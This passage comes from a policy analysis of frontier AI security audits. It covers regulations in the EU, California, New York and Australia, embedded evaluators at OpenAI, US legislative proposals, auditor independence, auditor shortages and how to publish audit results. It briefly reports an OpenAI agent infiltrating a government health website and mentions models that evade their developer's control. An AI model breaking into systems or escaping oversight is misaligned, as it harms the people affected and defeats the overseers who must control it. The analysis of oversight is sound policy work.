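| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office |
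| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights, and follow it | The state attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Passed, with implementation under way | A registry of AI auditors, and standards for them | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
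| Australian AI Standards | Government plan without a draft law | Security controls at every stage of development and deployment | A new regulator, with independent evaluations |

The word "adequate" in the EU Act is vague, but a voluntary code of practice makes it more specific. A company that signs the code has to specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to a claim that a test could refute. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. However, evaluating what a model can do doesn't show whether someone could steal it.

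A company can follow the code's structure and still describe weak security. METR (2025) published an example of a company framework that draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, but said it didn't believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

SB 53 has a similar gap, because a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. But the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a company's attestation more credible than an ordinary blog post.

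California is also preparing for outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom has sped up laws that create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These appear to be AB 1405 and SB 813. In November, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended making independent tests of AI models compulsory and cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Either change would require new legislation.

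Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluations of their models and report incidents rapidly. The government hasn't yet defined "frontier developer", "incident" or "rapidly", or set a start date. It has agreed to explore limits on using a company's own incident reports against it, but hasn't decided whether to adopt them. Such limits could make companies that fear liability more willing to report incidents.

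The UK is further behind on this point. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims and of statutory powers to access models.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company could meet that commitment with either a thorough attack test or a brief policy review. The accord will improve security only if the companies choose demanding auditors and give them enough access.

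An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time instead of visiting for a single test. Anthropic announced such a programme in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named assessors from four organisations.

The four outside organisations have limited access to OpenAI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

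OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets to protect, but much of the advantage of being inside a company comes from informal access. At the invented developer, the engineer who opened the connection in a hurry may well have mentioned it to a colleague in chat. An assessor who could read that chat might have found the fault without any sampling. If the assessor had met only approved staff, they would probably have said that all connections were covered.

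### Proposals in the United States

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November that names no author, goes much further. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and specify the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal bases this system on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

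Under the proposal, a team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would check whether its safeguards matched the hazard and protected the models from theft. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also undergo independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

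The idea fills a gap, since developers now decide for themselves when a model needs more protection. But a hazard level describes the harm a model could do, while RAND's security levels describe the attackers a company can stop. The agencies would have to link the two, for instance by requiring SL4 for models at a certain hazard level. Otherwise the examiners could agree that a model was dangerous without knowing how hard to attack its defences.

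Anthropic has pitched a draft bill with narrower grounds for government action. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Poor protection of a model's weights would probably not be enough on its own for the government to seek a block.

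Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would have fewer rules to follow in states such as California, New York and Illinois, where lawmakers have taken up frontier AI in SB 315. But a weak federal audit could replace a stronger state one.

Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits of frontier AI models before release, and her framework would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Both parties have shown interest in mandatory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

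### Auditors paid by the companies they check

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to judge it leniently. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. This would stop a company from paying more for a favourable result, but it could still hire a different evaluator the next year if it disliked the result. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lack independence or technical expertise.

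Pollution control provides good evidence for assigning auditors independently. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some of the factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

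The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Repeat audits are also harder to interpret in security. If a second team of attackers gets in where an earlier team failed, the earlier team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. A regulator could still learn something by repeating one audit in ten and comparing results over several years.

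### Too few auditors who can see secrets

A good audit of SL4 needs people who understand AI systems, can think like attackers working for a state, and have permission to see a developer's most sensitive work. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules relies on certified assessors who don't yet exist.

The audits may not require very many specialists. If ten developers each have two audits a year, and each audit takes 12 specialists three months, the work comes to 720 person-months a year, or 60 people working full time. But developers want to hire the same people and can probably pay more. The health department's experience also shows that the number of staff checking duties can fall even as those duties grow.

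Registries and licences help customers identify qualified auditors, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify some too, but none of these measures trains new auditors. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. That would provide some capacity sooner, although those testers have other systems to protect.

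Companies can also reduce how much secret work auditors have to see. An ordinary auditor can check access approvals without seeing any weights or research, while a small cleared team concentrates on the enclaves and hardware limits. A similar approach may work for data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with unreported training, without showing the auditor what it was computing. Although this would check for hidden training rather than theft, it shows that some checks can reveal very little.

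### Reports that help attackers

A detailed audit report could help attackers find a company's weaknesses, so publishing it in full would be reckless. But if everything about a test is secret, outsiders can't learn anything about security from it, however good it is. The US government's voluntary framework for testing models before release has this problem. It is confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a company took part.

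*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds at which its controls apply, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the attack tests secret.

The results could be divided in the same way. The company and its regulator would get the full report, and everyone else would get a short summary. The invented developer might publish this:

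> From 1 March to 31 August, five outside specialists made ten attempts to copy a 2-terabyte dummy file. They started with one engineer's password. One attempt succeeded, and our staff detected it after two days. We closed the route, and the testers confirmed on 20 September that it no longer works. Bribery and our overseas offices were out of bounds.

An attacker learns little from the summary except that one route used to exist and that the overseas offices may be worth investigating. The company could describe the restriction on those offices only in the full report. A customer learns who attacked, for how long and with what result, and can work out that after one success in ten attempts the true success rate could be as high as 39%. The company should delay the summary until it has fixed the fault, but only up to a deadline, because otherwise an embarrassing fault could keep the summary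 secret for years.

### Certificates mistaken for security

Customers seldom read the scope of a certificate, and the payment-card case shows that a company can hold one while known flaws remain unfixed. Similarly, the health department's inspector general found in 2024 that the department's audits were too narrow to assess effectively how well organisations protected electronic health records.

Making an attack test part of the certificate would be a better remedy than more paperwork, which is unlikely to solve this. The US nuclear regulator tests power plants this way, staging a mock assault on each one with trained attackers at least once every three years. If the exercise reveals a significant weakness, the operator has to correct it or put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. AI would need more frequent tests because its attackers' skills grow much faster, but requiring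 immediate action after a failed test would work just as well.

The invented trade group could adopt a similar rule. If outside testers extract the dummy file, the member company must restrict access to the real weights that day. It may not advertise its certificate again until a different team has tried and failed to extract the file by the same route and variations of it.
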